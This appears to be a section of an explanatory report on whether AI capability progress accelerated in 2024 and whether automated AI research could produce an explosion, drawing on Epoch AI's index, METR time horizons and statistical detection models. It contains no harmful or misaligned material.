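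Even perfect data on past progress might not reveal what automated research would do. Researchers usually infer the quality of algorithms, A, from the part of capability, C, that training compute, T, doesn't explain. Economists infer technology from output in much the same way. The inference needs a formula, and Cunningham and colleagues compare two:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms are useless without enough computing power. The two formulas give identical results until algorithms (A) overtake computing power (T), which automated research might cause. Capability would then keep rising under the first formula and stop at T² under the second. The second is a deliberately extreme case, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones, which the first formula can't explain.

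### The break in 2024

The best evidence of a break comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon also shows an acceleration, of 40 percent in October 2024.

Epoch AI also compared several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. These were the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, which all rely heavily on work that is easy to check.

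The best predictor on these three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In the terms of section one, this is a jump in both the level and the growth rate, rather than the ever steeper curve of an explosion.

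A later analysis by Epoch AI supports this reading. It finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. On that estimate, 14 points a year corresponds to an 8.6-fold yearly increase in compute, and 6 points to a 2.5-fold increase. A linear rise in the index is therefore steady exponential growth when measured in equivalent compute, which is also a reasonable scale. A balanced-growth model in which technology growth jumps once, in 2024, could represent it well.

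The two analyses date the break differently. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so they can't have caused an acceleration that began in April, but the April date may result from the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose the index rose by 6 points a year, jumped by 3.3 points in September, and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the second line would meet the first in April, five months before the jump. An analyst who fitted a curve with a bend but no jump would therefore probably date the change months too early.

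### Where the trend line starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles, each using data from a different starting year. The last column shows the equivalent yearly growth.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

With constant growth, the three estimates would differ only by chance, so the falling doubling times are evidence of an acceleration. But they don't show which kind, because doubling times would fall in this way after a single break, after several small ones, or during a continuous acceleration. Extrapolations from the three rows also diverge quickly. After two years, the last row implies a time horizon about 22 times as long as the first row does.

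Choosing a starting date because the trend seems to bend there tends to exaggerate the bend. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose at a rate of 17.6 points a year from o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, to o3 in April 2025. Moving the start three months later, to o1, lowers the rate to 13.4 points a year. The 90 percent confidence interval for o1-mini's score alone is 5 points wide, which is more than four months of progress at the recent pace.

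Using more history means relying on older data, and Epoch AI warns that its index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. METR suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, points out that this suggestion rested on only six data points. For the update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so some of the difference between its old and new estimates may come from the change in tasks. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, well below the 17-fold that the 89-day figure implies.

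The time horizon is also of little use for detecting a further break in 2026. According to Globaia, it had reached about 17 hours by April, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. Such a measure can become less useful as AI improves, because researchers run out of tasks that are hard enough.

The index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent. Both use scores from many of the same models, and developers train those models to do well at the kinds of work that tests can measure.

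### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A change of regime in 2024 doesn't mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Popst, a forum commenter, argues that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. He bases this on anecdotes, but better evidence also suggests it. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers (see section four) were still not clearly above zero in February 2025, ten months after Epoch AI's break.

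A new training method is a more likely cause. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. This could produce a temporary boost. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing power on a new method can increase that share a hundredfold, but after that, the computing power used for the method can grow only as fast as the company's total. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. On Epoch AI's index, the faster pace had continued into September 2026.

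That steady pace is some evidence against a strong loop so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the index kept rising in a straight line. But ideas getting harder to find could have offset AI's help. In that case, progress might have slowed without AI, and the loop could already be important despite the steady trend.

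Finding a loop requires separating AI's contribution from everything else that changed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that was attributable to AI. Both qualifiers matter, because a large new data centre could double a company's pace for a few months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly suggests that one striking test result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

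A more recent assessment may change this picture. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic independently and estimated, in a document dated 5 November 2026, that progress there had about doubled. METR's trend in test scores was steeper than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The trend can evidently depend as much on the last model included as on the first. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

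The two findings are compatible if the doubling is recent or if more computing power caused part of it. Even a lasting doubling caused entirely by AI need not be self-sustaining. If the pace doubled and then stayed at the new level, the company would have entered another steady phase.

### How many improvements would it take to notice?

Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would need to decide whether progress was accelerating, setting aside problems with scales and causes. In their model of automated AI research, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer compares two possible histories. In one, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, so software improves exponentially. In the other, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, and growth ends in an explosion.

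Suppose each improvement makes the software 10 percent better, and improvements arrive at a rate proportional to software quality to the power of 0.39, as in the explosion example in section four. Each improvement then multiplies the rate by 1.1^0.39, an increase of about 3.8 percent. After ten improvements, the average wait for the next one is 31 percent shorter. But individual waits in this model vary by about as much as their average length, so a few short waits would not show that the rate has risen.

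The evidence accumulates slowly at first and then quickly. If ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate with each improvement, the two histories differ by kℓ after k improvements. The information in each wait is proportional to the square of that difference, so the total over n waits grows roughly with ℓ²n³. For a small ℓ, the number of improvements the observer needs is therefore about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

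Here z depends on the chance of error the observer accepts. For a 5 percent chance in either direction, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. In the example, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.037, so the second factor is about 9.0 and n is about 29. By then, the software is about 16 times (1.1^29) as good as at the start.

The formula is an approximation, and the exact minimum is 30 improvements. The table gives exact minimums for improvements of different sizes, assuming an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The times are averages.

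| Each improvement makes the software | Improvements needed | Software quality by then | Months until the decision | Months left until the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% better | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice as good | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, an observer can recognise an acceleration while most of the time before the explosion remains, but if it consists of a few large steps, the observer can do almost nothing about the acceleration by the time they recognise it.

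Li and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. Their observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. The observer also knows the initial pace, how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have started with the first observation. The observer decides only once, whereas someone who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms and so need a stricter standard.

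Li and colleagues' calculation suggests, but does not prove, that an observer who doesn't know the initial pace would need to see about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the example, that means about 46 improvements, by which time the software would be 80 times as good. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations is enough to rule it out, because a weak enough acceleration would still look like steady growth.

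It isn't even clear what to count. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an OpenAI model, which the company released on 6 October 2026 and grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer of AI research would also have to decide what counts as one improvement and when it is reliable enough to include.

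Waiting for this kind of proof could be a mistake for anyone who needs time to prepare. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months and should have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the explosion. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the response has to begin while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In their example, a doubling takes 4.5 months from the start, so even a response begun on the first day would be too late to meet that target, and waiting for the statistical test would delay it by another 17 months.

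### Measuring the loop itself

Li and colleagues' limit applies to an observer who only watches improvements arrive. AI companies can also measure how their research works, which might reveal a strong feedback loop before the trend changes. For instance, they could test whether switching to a slightly better model raises research productivity by 9 percent, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, or by the 15 percent their rough calibration requires.

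Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to collect such data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how much they spend on running AI systems that do research, since no public data on this exist. In METR's note on the paper, two of the paper's authors say that companies have released a lot of useful data in the past six months but could release much more.

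Ord recommends that regulators consider requiring companies to report their generation times, which limit how explosive any acceleration can be. A generation time that kept shrinking would be a warning even if test scores still seemed to be growing normally.

But measuring the loop today cannot settle how the acceleration would end, because companies can measure the feedback only at capability levels they have already reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. The feedback could fall below the threshold if the easy improvements ran out, or rise above it once AI learned to do the research tasks that still need people.
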